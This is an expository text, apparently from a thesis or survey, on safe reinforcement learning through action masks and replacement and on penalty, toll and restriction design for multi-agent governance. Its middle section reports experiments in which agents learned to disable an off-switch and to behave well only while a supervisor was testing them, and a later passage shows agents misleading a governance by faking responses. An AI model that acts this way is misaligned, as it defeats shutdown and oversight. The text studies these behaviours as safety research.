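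Suppose a robot may change its speed by anything from −1 to 1 metre per second, but near a wall only by −0.4 to 0.4, and it chooses 0.9. A failsafe controller might substitute 0, random replacement would pick any number in the allowed range, and projection would give 0.4. Krasowski and colleagues also propose a mask that shrinks the whole range of choices to fit the allowed one. Here it multiplies every choice by 0.4, so 0.9 becomes 0.36. The mask also changes choices that were already allowed, so 0.2 becomes 0.08, whereas replacement and projection would leave it at 0.2.

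The methods also affect exploration differently. If an untrained robot picks its speed change uniformly, projection moves 30% of its choices to exactly −0.4 and another 30% to 0.4. Krasowski and colleagues found that this caused problems in practice, because an action at the edge of the safe range often leads to a state with even fewer safe actions. Small numerical errors also sometimes left the projection without a solution. Random replacement instead keeps the agent exploring. With the scores from the three-action example, it would make the robot recharge 58% of the time and wait 42%, compared with 73% and 27% under a mask.

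The agent's learning depends on whether the training data contain the action it chose or the one the system executed, and on whether the designer adds a penalty for each intervention. Krasowski and colleagues tested these variants on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small drone, with five algorithms and ten runs each. None of the protected agents left the safe states, while unprotected agents still did so after training had converged. On the drone, replacement gave a higher average reward than projection or masking. Recording the chosen action with a constant penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection. Recording the executed action helped projection but harmed replacement, particularly with PPO, which is designed to learn from data generated by its current policy.

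This penalty can be tiny, unlike one that must deter the agent by itself. An agent that chooses a forbidden action gets the value of the substitute, minus the penalty. The substitute is one of the allowed actions or a random mixture of them, so it cannot be worth more than the best allowed action. Any penalty above zero therefore makes the forbidden choice strictly worse than the best allowed action, however much the agent would have gained from carrying it out. The agent in front of the door needed a larger penalty only because a rejected attempt let it stand still without losing reward, which none of its allowed actions did.

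The comparison does not show whether replacement is better than masking. Krasowski and colleagues used a mask for continuous actions that works only if the allowed actions form a box with the same centre as the full action range. They report mixed results with it on the drone. They found masking effective and easy to implement for actions that a program can list.

### Masks for continuous actions

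Steering angles and motor forces are continuous, so a mask can't remove forbidden actions from a list. The allowed set is also seldom just a separate range for each variable. For example, a drone may be allowed to run either of its two rotors fast, but not while the other is slow. Stolz and colleagues therefore built masks for *convex* sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points.

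- **Ray mask.** The program draws a line from the centre c of the allowed set through the chosen action a and moves the action inwards along it. If λ is the distance from c to the edge of the full action space in this direction and λ′ the distance to the edge of the allowed set, the executed action is c + (λ′/λ)(a − c).
- **Generator mask.** The designer describes the allowed set by its centre and a few vectors, called generators. The agent picks a number between −1 and 1 for each vector, and the program adds the scaled vectors to the centre. Every possible choice then gives an allowed action.
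- **Distributional mask.** The program sets the probability density outside the allowed set to zero and rescales the rest, as the softmax mask does. No formula exists for sampling from the result, so the program approximates it with a random walk inside the set.

The ray mask leaves the policy gradient unchanged. It rescales the action space in a way that doesn't depend on the network's weights, so the factor this adds to the action's probability density drops out of the derivative. The distributional mask divides by the probability of the allowed set, which does depend on the weights. Stolz and colleagues could not compute the derivative of this term and treated it as zero. They suggest this approximation may explain why the distributional mask learned slightly less well.

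Stolz and colleagues compared the masks with random replacement and with unmasked PPO on four tasks, with ten runs each. In one task, an agent has to reach a goal behind an obstacle, and on average 70% of the actions are safe. The generator mask achieved an average return of 19 on this task, the ray mask −20, replacement −60 and unmasked PPO −71. On two drone tasks, where only about a quarter of the actions were safe, replacement did about as well as the masks. They conclude from these three tasks that masking works better when the allowed set is not too small.

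The fourth task is an exception to that pattern. A simulated walker had a limit on the total power of its joints, which ruled out more than 92% of the actions, and an episode ended when the agent exceeded it. Here the ray mask earned 1,942, the generator mask 1,444, replacement 235 and unmasked PPO about 1. This may be because the walker's set of allowed actions is the same in every state, while the sets in the other tasks change from moment to moment, but four tasks are too few to tell. With no power limit, unmasked PPO earned only slightly more than the ray mask, although it used forbidden actions almost all the time.

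The ray and generator masks made training about 2.7 and 1.6 times slower than unmasked PPO. On the walker, the distributional mask was about 170 times slower, and Stolz and colleagues left it out of that test. All three masks work only if the allowed actions form one connected set. A car that may pass an obstacle on the left or right, but must not drive straight on, has two separate sets of allowed steering angles, and none of these masks can represent both.

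### What an agent learns from an overridden choice

A mask is visible to the learning algorithm, but a supervisor's intervention after the agent has chosen an action may not be. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that common algorithms learn quite different things in that case. The paper extends the MDP with a rule that gives the probability of each executed action, given the state and the agent's policy.

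Interventions don't change the values that Q-learning converges to. If a supervisor stops nine out of ten low-battery searches and sends the robot to the charger, the training data record what the robot actually did. A search that goes through is worth 3 cans plus the value of what follows, which the update calculates as if the robot will be free to take its best action. The estimates therefore converge to the values of the unsupervised problem, 6 for searching on a low battery and 3 for recharging. The robot keeps choosing to search, and once the supervisor leaves, it strands itself every second step.

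The proof requires the agent to execute every action in every state repeatedly, which a complete ban rules out. If the supervisor stops every low-battery search, the robot gets no data on searching in that state, and its estimate of the action's value never changes. If that estimate starts at 0, the robot soon prefers to recharge, but if it starts at 10, the robot will choose to search forever and depend on the supervisor to stop it each time. If the data record the action the robot chose instead of the one it executed, searching and recharging both have an estimated value of 2, because both end at the charger. A small penalty for each intervention then makes recharging the better choice.

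Other algorithms do take interventions into account. *Evolution strategies* try many policies and keep those with the highest total reward, so they adapt to anything that affects the reward, including the supervisor. *Sarsa* resembles Q-learning, but its update uses the value of the agent's next action instead of the maximum. If this is the action the supervisor allowed, Sarsa accounts for interventions in later steps but not in the current one. If the update draws the next action from the agent's own policy, Sarsa ignores interventions altogether.

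Ignoring the supervisor has an advantage, because an agent that accounts for interventions can raise its reward by avoiding them. Leike and colleagues count this among the basic alignment problems, since such an agent may have an incentive to disable measures that limit what it can do. Langlois and Everitt trained agents in a small grid world with an off-switch. Q-learning and the version of Sarsa that ignores interventions left the switch alone, while evolution strategies and the other version of Sarsa learned to disable it. In a second grid, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. The algorithms that had left the switch alone did worse here because they drank the whisky, ignoring the damage to their later actions just as they had ignored the supervisor.

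In a third experiment, the reward was flawed and a supervisor tested the agent's policy in a simulation. Q-learning exploited the flaw even during the test, so the supervisor caught it and it earned little reward. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaved well in the test and exploited the flaw elsewhere. Langlois and Everitt call the Q-learning agent arguably preferable despite its lower reward, because its behaviour shows the supervisor that the reward is wrong.

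A masked agent trained with policy gradients also takes the mask into account, since it learns the values of the restricted problem. This is usually desirable, as when the robot learns that a low-battery state is worth less because it can't search in that state. But if the mask relies on readings that the agent's actions can affect, the agent may gain by changing them, so the designer has to prevent this.

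### A mask learned from rejections

In many systems, nobody can supply a list of allowed actions, but the environment reports when it rejects an action. Seurin and colleagues use these reports to train a network that predicts which actions are valid. Each visit to a state labels only the action the agent tried, so the network has to generalise to the others.

They could have used the predictions as a mask. Instead, they use them in the extra training term that keeps forbidden actions below valid ones, a *classification loss*. For a forbidden action a⁻ that ranks too high, the term is

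Q(s, a⁻) − min [ Q(s, a) − m ],

where the minimum runs over the actions that the network considers valid and m is the margin. If two valid actions are worth 1.0 and 0.7, the forbidden one 0.99 and the margin is 0.1, the term is 0.99 − 0.6 = 0.39, and training pushes the forbidden action towards 0.6.

Seurin and colleagues prefer a loss that lowers the values of forbidden actions to removing those actions, because predictions of which actions are forbidden can be wrong. If a learned mask removes a valid action, the agent never tries it again and so never discovers the mistake, which can do lasting damage to the policy. A value that is too low can still recover. In their experiments, poor predictions early in training did not hurt the agent. With the loss, the agent may still attempt forbidden actions. This is acceptable as long as the environment rejects them, but the loss would be a weak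 safeguard without that protection.

### Somebody has to know what to block

An agent that learns a ban by trial and error has to break it first. Leike and colleagues point to a second difficulty, which is that the agent may face disturbances such as unfamiliar situations or inputs designed by an adversary to mislead it. What the agent has learned about a penalty is stored in the same network as the rest of its behaviour, where an unusual input can disrupt it. A block outside the network works from the first step and doesn't depend on what the network has learned. Leike and colleagues list side-constraints among the approaches to unacceptable outcomes, along with changes to how the agent learns its reward.

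Removing forbidden actions requires a way to identify them in each state. In μRTS, the game engine can do this from the rules. For a physical machine, Krasowski and colleagues require a function that verifies whether an action is safe in a given state. The function may reject some safe actions but must never accept an unsafe one, so it needs a model of the machine that covers every possible disturbance, and sensors whose errors stay within known bounds. One of the methods they survey becomes infeasible for systems with more than four state variables. If the function rejects too many safe actions, the agent can do only trivial things, such as standing at the side of the road forever.

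The function also has to account for the states that follow an action. The guarantee rests on an argument by induction, in which an action counts as safe only if every state it can lead to is safe and offers at least one safe action. For the robot whose charger overheats, a mask with only the two bans that apply when the battery is low would fail this test, and the designer would have to notice this and forbid searching when the battery is high too. A penalty would spread backwards through the Bellman equation, so the agent would learn to plan around it without the designer working out these consequences.

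The amount of computation needed to remove unsafe actions depends on the method. A failsafe controller has to supply only one safe action, however many the agent could choose from. A mask needs the whole set of safe actions, so if the agent chooses from a list, the computation grows with the length of the list. If the mask allows only one or two of the safe actions, the agent cannot learn which safe action is best.

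### Agents that write text

A language model also chooses by softmax. It produces text in tokens, which are often parts of words, and at each step it assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary. A program can mask some tokens, for example to ensure that the output is a valid date or a well-formed command. Masking harmful text is harder because the harm seldom lies in a single token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ different texts of 200 tokens. Nobody can sort them all into allowed and forbidden, and for many the answer would depend on who is asking and why.

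Actions outside the text are easier to block. A language model that works as an agent acts through *tool calls*, structured requests to send an email, change a file or make a payment. A separate program carries out these calls and can reject them. The developer can leave a tool out, limit it to certain folders or amounts, or have a person approve each use. In Li and Shi's experiment, an agent must read a file before changing it. A program that records past calls could enforce this rule by rejecting the change instead of penalising it. It can also return a message that explains the rejection, so the model can tell a rejected call from an action that had no effect.

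Such a block is more precise when the tool is narrower. Leike and colleagues remark that a single robot arm is more constrained than an agent that uses the internet through a web browser. A tool that can transfer money only to three approved accounts permits three kinds of transfer. A browser or a command line is also a single tool, but it permits an enormous number of actions, and the developer again has to tell good ones from bad ones.

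The developer depends on training to control what the model says and to prevent harmful uses of permitted tools. The program that delivers the model's text cannot distinguish misleading advice, or a summary that leaves out an inconvenient fact, from any other text. A second model can check each answer before it is sent and replace a bad one with a refusal. This is a kind of action replacement, but the check is learned, so it lets some bad answers through and blocks some good ones. It makes violations rarer but does not provide the guarantee that a verified list of actions does.

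## Why one penalty does not deter every agent

A governance that cannot block an action has to make it unattractive, and a single penalty has to do this for every agent it governs. With a single agent, the penalty only had to exceed the gain g from the forbidden action, because the designer subtracted it directly from the agent's reward. A governance outside the agents usually penalises them in different units, such as money, credits or waiting time. How much this matters to an agent depends on its *valuation* v, the number of its own reward units that one unit of penalty is worth to it.

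A penalty p costs the agent vp, so it deters the agent only if vp > g, and the deterrence threshold is g/v. For four agents that would each gain 10 from the forbidden action, the thresholds are:

| Valuation v | Deterrence threshold g/v |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0 | None |

A penalty of 15 deters the first two agents but not the third, and no penalty deters the fourth. Oesterle mentions this last case as a basic limit of reward shaping, which does not work on agents that do not react to sanctions.

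The problem remains even when the governance can add the penalty directly to each agent's reward. Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by 100 leaves its optimal policy unchanged, so the scale of its rewards is arbitrary and cannot be inferred from its behaviour. Oesterle gives the example of one agent with rewards between 0 and 10 and another with rewards between 100 and 1,000. If a violation gains each agent a tenth of its range, the gains are 1 and 90. A penalty of 5 deters the first agent but hardly affects the second. A penalty of 100 deters both, but it is ten times the first agent's range, so it can cause the training problems of an oversized penalty.

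Oesterle, Bartelt and colleagues conclude in *Self-Learning Governance of Black-Box Multi-Agent Systems* that sanctions depend on two assumptions: that agents care about sanctions, and that they all care to a comparable degree. They consider neither assumption safe when the governance did not build the agents and can only observe their behaviour.

### Where the differences come from

Agents can also differ in how they discount, what they can pay and how likely they think the governance is to catch them. Suppose an agent expects the governance to detect a violation with probability q and to collect the penalty k steps later. If its discount factor is γ and it can pay at most w, its expected loss from a violation is

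v · q · γᵏ · min(p, w),

and the penalty deters it only if this is more than g. The table starts from an agent with g = 10 and v = 1 that expects a certain and immediate penalty and can pay any amount. Each later row changes only what it names.

| Agent | Deterrence threshold |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 |
| Gains 30 from the violation | 30 |
| Pays 20 steps later, γ = 0.99 | 12.2 |
| Pays 20 steps later, γ = 0.9 | 82 |
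| Expects detection in 5% of cases | 200 |
| Can pay at most 8 | None |

If the penalty is 9, all of these agents break the rule, so an observer can't tell them apart by that behaviour, but they call for different measures. Collecting the penalty sooner helps deter the agent that discounts heavily. If the agent that expects to escape underestimates how often the governance catches violators, publishing that rate may be enough to deter it. Raising the penalty does not deter the agent that can pay only 8.

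### Two firms and one fine

The gain from a violation can also depend on what the other agents do. Oesterle and Sharon (2022), in *Socially Optimal Non-discriminatory Restrictions for Continuous-Action Games*, use the Cournot game, a standard economic model in which two firms decide at the same time how much to produce. The price is 120 minus their total output (and never below zero), and each unit costs 12 to make. A firm that produces q₁ while its rival produces q₂ therefore earns

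q₁ · (108 − q₁ − q₂).

A firm's most profitable output is 54 − q₂/2, where q₂ is the other firm's output. If both firms follow this rule, they each produce 36 and earn 36 · 36 = 1,296. If a cap limited each firm to 27, each would earn 27 · 54 = 1,458. Oesterle and Sharon use the example to show that a restriction can make every player better off. The only players here are the two firms. The cap also raises the price from 48 to 66, and the model does not include the customers' loss.

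Suppose the governance cannot physically enforce the cap and instead fines any firm that exceeds it. If its rival keeps producing 27, a firm earns the most by producing 54 − 13.5 = 40.5. Its profit is then 40.5 · 40.5 = 1,640.25, which is 182.25 more than it would earn by complying. A fine of 200 therefore deters a firm with a valuation of 1, but not a firm with a valuation of 0.1, such as a subsidiary whose parent company pays nine tenths of its fines. The fine reduces that firm's reward by only 20, and its deterrence threshold is 1,822.5.

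| | Firm with v = 1 | Firm with v = 0.1 | Total before fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1,296 | 1,296 | 2,592 |
| Both comply | 1,458 | 1,458 | 2,916 |
| Fine of 200 | 1,093.5 | 1,640.25 | 2,733.75 |

With the fine, the compliant firm earns 27 · 40.5 = 1,093.5, 202.5 less than it earned without a rule. It still complies, because exceeding the cap would now gain it only about 46 before the fine. A governance that tracks total profit would record an improvement over having no rule, even though the compliant firm earns less.

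This outcome can occur even when the firms have the same valuation. Suppose both have a valuation of 1 and the fine is 100. If both comply, either could gain 182.25 in profit by exceeding the cap, so one of them will. Once it produces 40.5, the other would gain only 46 by exceeding the cap, which is less than the fine, so it stays at 27. The firms cannot both keep violating either, because at outputs of 36 each, a firm that returned to 27 would lose 81 in profit and save 100 in fines. If neither firm randomises, every equilibrium has exactly one violator for any fine between 81 and 182.25. Which firm violates may depend only on which one first tried a higher output.

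### Raising the fine or setting one for each firm

The governance could set the fine high enough to deter the firm that minds it least, say at 2,000. If the governance never makes a mistake, both firms comply and neither pays, so the size of the fine does no harm. But suppose it wrongly flags each compliant firm in 5% of rounds. The firm with a valuation of 1, which a much lower fine would have deterred, then loses an average of 100 per round out of the 162 it gained from the cap. The other firm loses the equivalent of 10. If the error rate is above 8.1%, the more sensitive firm would be better off without the rule.

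A fine of 2,000 may also be impossible to collect. If the governance can take at most the 1,640.25 that the less sensitive firm earned in the round, that firm counts the loss as only 164. It gains 182.25 by exceeding the cap, so it will do so however large the official fine is.

Setting a separate fine for each firm, 200 for the first and 2,000 for the second, would avoid overburdening the sensitive one. But the governance would have to know the firms' valuations, which are private. If it asks, the second firm has an incentive to claim a valuation of 1, because it would then get a fine of 200, which it would ignore. Oesterle and Sharon add that treating players differently raises ethical questions and is impossible when the governance cannot tell them apart. On a trading platform, for instance, an agent with a high personal fine might open a new account.

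Another approach is to use a penalty whose effect does not depend on how agents value money. Shutting a firm out of the market for the next round costs it 1,458 in profit, discounted by one round, regardless of who pays its fines. This is enough to deter any firm with a discount factor above 0.125. But a governance that can exclude firms has considerable power over them, and could perhaps have enforced the cap directly.

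Sun, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider a system where no authority can fine or block agents, so they have the other agents punish violators. A detector flags agents that break the rules. Compliant agents then maximise their own reward minus a multiple of the average reward they observe flagged agents receiving, so they learn to withhold resources from violators. In one simulation, eight of ten agents always complied and the other two could choose whether to comply. Sun and colleagues report that with this boycott, mutual compliance became an equilibrium.

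A boycott reduces what the violator gets from the environment, so it avoids the problem of converting a fine into reward. But the agents must share a resource and see how much the others collect, and Sun and colleagues assume that at least 80% of them comply from the start. The compliant agents must also be willing to train on the changed reward, which may mean giving up some of their own income to reduce the violator's.

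### One toll for many kinds of driver

Research on road tolls provides the strongest evidence that a uniform charge can work for agents with different valuations. Suppose drivers can take a short road, where the travel time equals the fraction of drivers using it, or a long road, where the travel time is always 1. Without a toll, they all take the short road because the long one is never faster, so their travel time is 1. If half of them took each road, the average time would be 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.75.

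Let the valuation v now be how much travel time a driver would give up to save one unit of toll, and suppose valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 2. With a toll of 0.5 on the short road and half the drivers using it, a driver's travel time plus the toll converted to time is 0.5 + 0.5v on the short road and 1 on the long road. Drivers with a valuation below 1 take the short road and the rest take the long one, which is the split the governance wants. To set this toll, the governance needs to know only the median valuation, not each driver's.

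Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2002) prove in *Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users* that such tolls exist for any network of roads between one origin and one destination. The older rule charges each driver for the delay they cause others. It also gives a toll of 0.5 in the example, but extending it to drivers with different valuations had required charging people different tolls on the same road.

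Their proof starts from an arbitrary set of tolls and adjusts each one, much as an algorithm adjusts a multiplier. If f is the present traffic on a road and f* the traffic in the best flow, the new toll is

old toll + f/f* − 1,

kept between zero and a large upper limit. A toll therefore rises on a road with too much traffic and falls on one with too little. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, at least one set of tolls stays the same under this adjustment, and Cole and colleagues show that it produces the best flow. The theorem guarantees that the tolls exist but does not say that repeated adjustment will find them. For a limited number of driver types and roads on which delays grow at a steady or increasing rate, they also give an efficient method of computing the tolls.

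Fleischer, Jain and Mahdian (2004) extended the result to drivers with many origins and destinations. Their proof constructs the tolls with a linear program that stays small if there are few driver types. *Edge Pricing of Multicommodity Networks for Heterogeneous Selfish Users* makes the same extension, with the aim of finding tolls under which every equilibrium minimises total travel time.

These results also cover some bans. In Braess' paradox, the best flow can leave a road empty, and the theorem then gives tolls that keep drivers off it. This is consistent with the threshold g/v because Cole and colleagues assume that every driver has a valuation above zero. Even the least sensitive driver then has a finite threshold, and a toll above it deters every driver. Without this assumption, the result fails even with two roads. If 60% of the drivers in the example ignored tolls, no toll could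 get half of the traffic onto the long road.

Setting the right toll also requires knowing how drivers' valuations are distributed. If they really lie between 0 and 0.4, a toll of 0.5 leaves 83% of drivers on the short road, and the average time is 0.86 instead of 0.75. A toll of 2.5 would be needed to bring the average down to 0.75.

Finally, the model has so many drivers that no individual affects the traffic. This makes the distribution easier to learn, because a driver who lies in a survey hardly changes the toll and so gains little. With two firms, either one can change the fine by misreporting its valuation, and knowing the distribution means knowing both valuations. The toll result therefore applies better to road traffic than to a market with a few large firms.

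The right tolls may exist but be too high to use. Cole and colleagues show that the tolls needed to produce the best flow can be extremely high, even when all drivers have the same valuation. In the two-road example nobody is worse off, but the drivers who care least about money get the faster road, as they also did in one of Oesterle's traffic simulations.

### When a fine changes the gain

The threshold g/v treats an agent's gain and valuation as fixed while the governance changes the penalty. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, tested this assumption at about ten day-care centres in Haifa, where a teacher had to stay after closing time when parents collected their children late. According to the paper's 1998 draft, they only counted late parents for the first four weeks. For the next twelve weeks, parents who came more than 10 minutes late had to pay 10 shekels per child.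 Then they removed the fine.

The number of late parents rose significantly under the fine and did not fall after the fine was removed. A common explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting and now saw the fine as payment for a service. If the guilt was worth 25 shekels to a parent and the 10-shekel fine replaced it, being late became 15 shekels cheaper. Removing the fine does not necessarily bring the guilt back.

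Gneezy and Rustichini emphasise that a fine can change what parents know, because their agreement with the day-care centre does not spell out everything that might follow from being late. Parents who had worried about losing their child's place, for example, may have concluded that the worst consequence was a 10-shekel fine. This could also explain why parents kept arriving late after the fine ended, since they would not forget what they had learned.

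The study tested only one small fine, so it does not show that fines fail in general. In the example with guilt worth 25 shekels, a fine of 30 would have reduced lateness. The data were also weekly averages for each centre, which cannot show whether the same few parents were late every week. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) therefore used the same design again, mainly to collect more detailed data.

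A trained agent has no equivalent of guilt unless its designer builds one into the reward, but a small penalty can still make it more willing to break a rule if it initially expected a worse outcome. Suppose an agent's initial value estimate for a forbidden action is −50 and its first violation brings a net reward of −10. The estimate then rises. The agent still avoids the action as long as something better is available, but it will violate the rule for smaller gains than before.

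### Learning the right incentives

A governance can try to infer agents' valuations from their behaviour instead of asking for them. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026) describes a planner that commits to a rule for turning actions into rewards or penalties without knowing the agents' private costs, then revises the rule as it observes their responses.

For example, suppose a delivery robot earns 10a − a²/2 for driving at speed a, and the governance charges it t per unit of speed. A robot that multiplies this charge by its valuation v does best at a speed of 10 − vt. If one robot drives at 9 and another at 6 when the charge is 2, their valuations must be 0.5 and 2. To slow both to a speed of 4, the governance has to charge the first robot 12 per unit of speed and the second 3.

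Agents' responses are noisy, so the governance has to repeat such tests, using charges that it knows may be wrong. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) alternates between charges chosen to gather information and charges based on the current estimates. It also proves that, under a condition on the agents' costs, a charge that depends linearly on each agent's own action works as well as any more complicated convex one. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) extends the approach to agents whose actions have lasting effects. Its planner adds random variations to the incentives, gradually shrinks these variations, and provably learns the agents' preferences. The payments also balance exactly, so the planner needs no outside money, which answers one of Oesterle and Sharon's objections to reward shaping, that it may require an arbitrary amount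 of money.

These guarantees assume that agents respond to each incentive according to their present interests. A robot that knows how the governance learns can earn more by misleading it. If the robot with a valuation of 0.5 drives at 6 during the test, it loses 4.5 in that round, but the governance classifies it as the more sensitive type and charges it 3 instead of 12. It can then drive at 8.5 and earn about 36 per round instead of 8, until the governance tests it again. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) cites work by Scheid and colleagues on this kind of manipulation, in which agents misreport or produce misleading observations.

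Agents' responses to penalties are harder to learn for forbidden actions than for speeds, even if the agents are honest. The governance can infer how strongly a robot responds to a charge from its speed, but when a firm either breaks the cap or keeps to it, the governance learns only whether the fine is above the firm's threshold. Suppose the governance knows that the less sensitive firm's threshold lies between 0 and 2,000, and halves the range with each test. After eight tests it knows the threshold to within 8 units, but the firm has broken the cap in five of them. A governance that wants no violations cannot learn the fine this way.

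Some learned incentives are designed for purposes other than forbidding actions. In *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a leader makes side payments to independent and differing followers, such as the passengers of a ride-sharing platform, and weighs the payments' effect against their cost. The leader may give up on followers who are too expensive to influence, which is sensible for encouraging early bookings but would defeat a ban. *GOV-REK* (Rana, Oesterle and Brinkmann, 2024) describes a governance that searches for extra rewards to help agents learn to cooperate, for instance in delivering a package together. It tries many reward patterns briefly, then trains the better ones for longer. Rana and colleagues intend the extra rewards to be potential-based, and such rewards cannot forbid an optimal action. They normalise the rewards for this purpose, but normalising alone does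 not turn a reward into a difference of potentials.

Agents can also sanction or reward each other. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) lists several such mechanisms and notes that the number of joint actions and the need to consider equilibria limit how well incentive learning scales.

### Violations concentrated in a few agents

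The average number of violations may not show that a penalty is too small for some agents. Suppose each of 100 agents can gain 10 from a forbidden action in every round. Sixty have a valuation of 1, thirty-five have 0.5 and five have 0.05, so their thresholds are 10, 20 and 200.

| Penalty | Violations per round | Change from no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – |
| 15 | 40 | −60% |
| 25 | 5 | −95% |
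| 150 | 5 | −95% |
| 210 | 0 | −100% |

At a penalty of 25, the policy looks like a success, but the same five agents commit every remaining violation. Raising the penalty sixfold changes nothing, so these violations could be mistaken for noise. An algorithm that adjusts one multiplier for all agents makes the problem worse if its budget is an average. With a budget of 5 violations per round, the multiplier stops rising just above 20, and the five agents break the rule in every round while the system stays within its budget.

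Counting violations separately for each agent shows whether they come from random exploration or from a few agents that the penalty does not deter. If the remaining violations came from random exploration, each of the 100 agents would break the rule about five times in 100 rounds. Here, five agents break it 100 times each and the others never do. A governance system that cannot identify agents can't make this comparison, but it can briefly raise the penalty and see whether the violations stop. If a few insensitive agents are responsible, violations stay level until the penalty passes their threshold and then disappear. Violations from random exploration continue at any penalty.

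An agent with a high violation count is not necessarily less sensitive to the penalty than the others. In the Cournot game with a fine of 100, one of two identical firms commits all the violations. The governance can test for a difference in sensitivity by making the violator comply for a while, for example with a higher fine for that firm alone. If the other firm then starts to exceed the cap, the original fine is too low for both, and permanently raising it for the first firm would only change which firm breaks the rule.

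## Designing a restriction for many agents

If a governance can physically stop both firms in the Cournot game from producing more than 27 units, it does not need to know how much a fine would deter either firm. It still has to decide which actions to forbid, which is difficult with many agents because each agent responds to the ban and then to the other agents' responses.

### The restricted multi-agent system

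Oesterle models this situation as an *action-space restricted multi-agent system*. The model is a stochastic game with two additions, a restriction function ρᵢ for each agent i and a utility function u for the governance. Every step has four parts:

1. The governance observes the state s and gives each agent i a set of allowed actions ρᵢ(s).
2. Each agent chooses an action from this set, guided by its observation and its own reward.
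3. The joint action determines the next state and the agents' rewards, which the governance leaves unchanged.
4. The governance evaluates the new state with u.

The governance looks for restriction functions that maximize u once the agents have adapted to them. Often u is the sum of the agents' rewards, known as *social welfare*, but it can be unrelated to those rewards. For example, the operator of a trading platform may want stable prices, while the traders want profit.

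Oesterle also tracks the *degree of restriction*, the share of actions that the governance forbids. Between two restrictions with the same utility, he prefers the one that forbids less. One reason is that the governance may not know what the agents want, so it has to leave them room to pursue their own goals. Another is that a market may attract fewer participants if it leaves them little freedom.

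If the governance could restrict each agent differently, it could in principle work out the best joint action and leave each agent only its own part of it. The agents would then no longer decide anything, and the governance would have to solve the whole problem alone. Two of Oesterle's three methods therefore treat agents alike. One gives every agent the same restriction, and the other gives the same options to all agents that make the same observation.

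### Social laws and electronic institutions

In 1995, Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed *social laws* so that artificial agents could coexist successfully without a controller directing each of them. For instance, if all robots in a warehouse keep to the right, they avoid head-on collisions even though nobody plans their routes. The designer writes these laws before the system starts and doesn't change them while it runs.

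According to Oesterle, fixed laws can fail in two ways. They may be so strict that agents have no real choices left, or they may allow strategies that the designer did not foresee and that learning agents will eventually find.

*Electronic institutions* grew out of Noriega's 1997 thesis on auctions, which took a fish market as its model. An electronic institution is software that mediates between the agents' private decisions and the goals of the whole system. It defines the agents' roles, the order in which they interact, and what they may and may not do. In early versions, the designer fixed all the rules in advance. Later, "autonomic" versions adapted the rules while the agents interacted, for example with a genetic algorithm, which varies a set of rules at random and keeps the variants that work best.

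Some rules in an electronic institution are norms that agents can break, while the institution enforces others. Oesterle uses only the enforced rules and looks for ways to compute or learn them.

### A ban that helps both players

Oesterle and Sharon turn Braess' paradox, in which closing a road improves traffic, into a two-player game. Each player chooses a, b or c, and b is the best reply to anything the other player does. Both therefore choose b and receive 1 each. If the governance forbids b for both, there are two equilibria. In each, one player chooses a, the other chooses c, and both receive 2.

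The players could not achieve this by promising each other to avoid b. If only one of them chooses b, the two payoffs add up to 5. The other player receives at most 1, because otherwise b would not be the best reply to b. The player who chose b therefore receives at least 4, so either player could at least double their payoff of 2 by breaking the promise. The ban works because it removes this option for both players.

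A governance that could restrict the players individually would achieve a higher total welfare of 5 by assigning b to one player and a or c to the other. The player assigned a or c would be no better off than without any rule. Forbidding b for both players gives a lower total of 4, but it doubles each player's payoff compared with having no rule.

### A ban that does harm

A ban can also lower welfare, even if nobody was using the forbidden action. The table shows a player's payoff in another game with three actions, which is the same for both players.

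| Own action | Other plays a | Other plays b | Other plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The only equilibrium is for both to play a, which gives a total of 8. If both played b, each would gain by switching to c, and c is a poor choice against every action except b. Now suppose the governance forbids c because it seems useless. Both playing a is still an equilibrium, but so is both playing b, because neither player can switch to c. The total there is 4, and players who start there, or end up there after a disturbance, have no reason to leave.

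The governance cannot choose which equilibrium the players reach, so Oesterle and Sharon judge a restriction R by the worst one:

S(R) = min u(a), taken over all equilibria a of the game restricted to R.

They consider only equilibria in which no player randomises. By this measure, forbidding b in the Braess game raises S from 2 to 4, while forbidding c in the other game lowers it from 8 to 4.

### Searching for the best restriction

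When agents choose from a continuous range, such as an output between 0 and 108, there are infinitely many possible restrictions. Oesterle and Sharon narrow the search by showing that an equilibrium remains an equilibrium if the restriction forbids none of the actions used in it. Every agent can continue as before and has fewer alternatives, so it still cannot gain by deviating alone.

It follows that a restriction can raise the utility of the worst equilibrium only if it forbids at least one action used there. Forbidding anything else leaves that equilibrium in place and may add a worse one, as the ban on c did. The search algorithm therefore removes only actions that agents use in the worst equilibrium. Oesterle and Sharon call it SOAR, short for Socially Optimal Action-Space Restrictor, and Oesterle's thesis presents it under the name AROGU. It works as follows:

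1. Put the full range of actions in a queue and record the utility of its worst equilibrium as the best so far.
2. Take the next restriction from the queue and find its worst equilibrium.
3. For each action used in this equilibrium, create a new restriction by removing a small interval around the action, from ε below it to ε above it.
4. Discard new restrictions that are empty or that have come up before, and put the others in the queue. If the worst equilibrium of one of them beats the best so far, record it.
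5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty, then return the best restriction.

The algorithm adds a new restriction to the queue even if it is worse than the one before, because the path to a good restriction can lead through bad ones.

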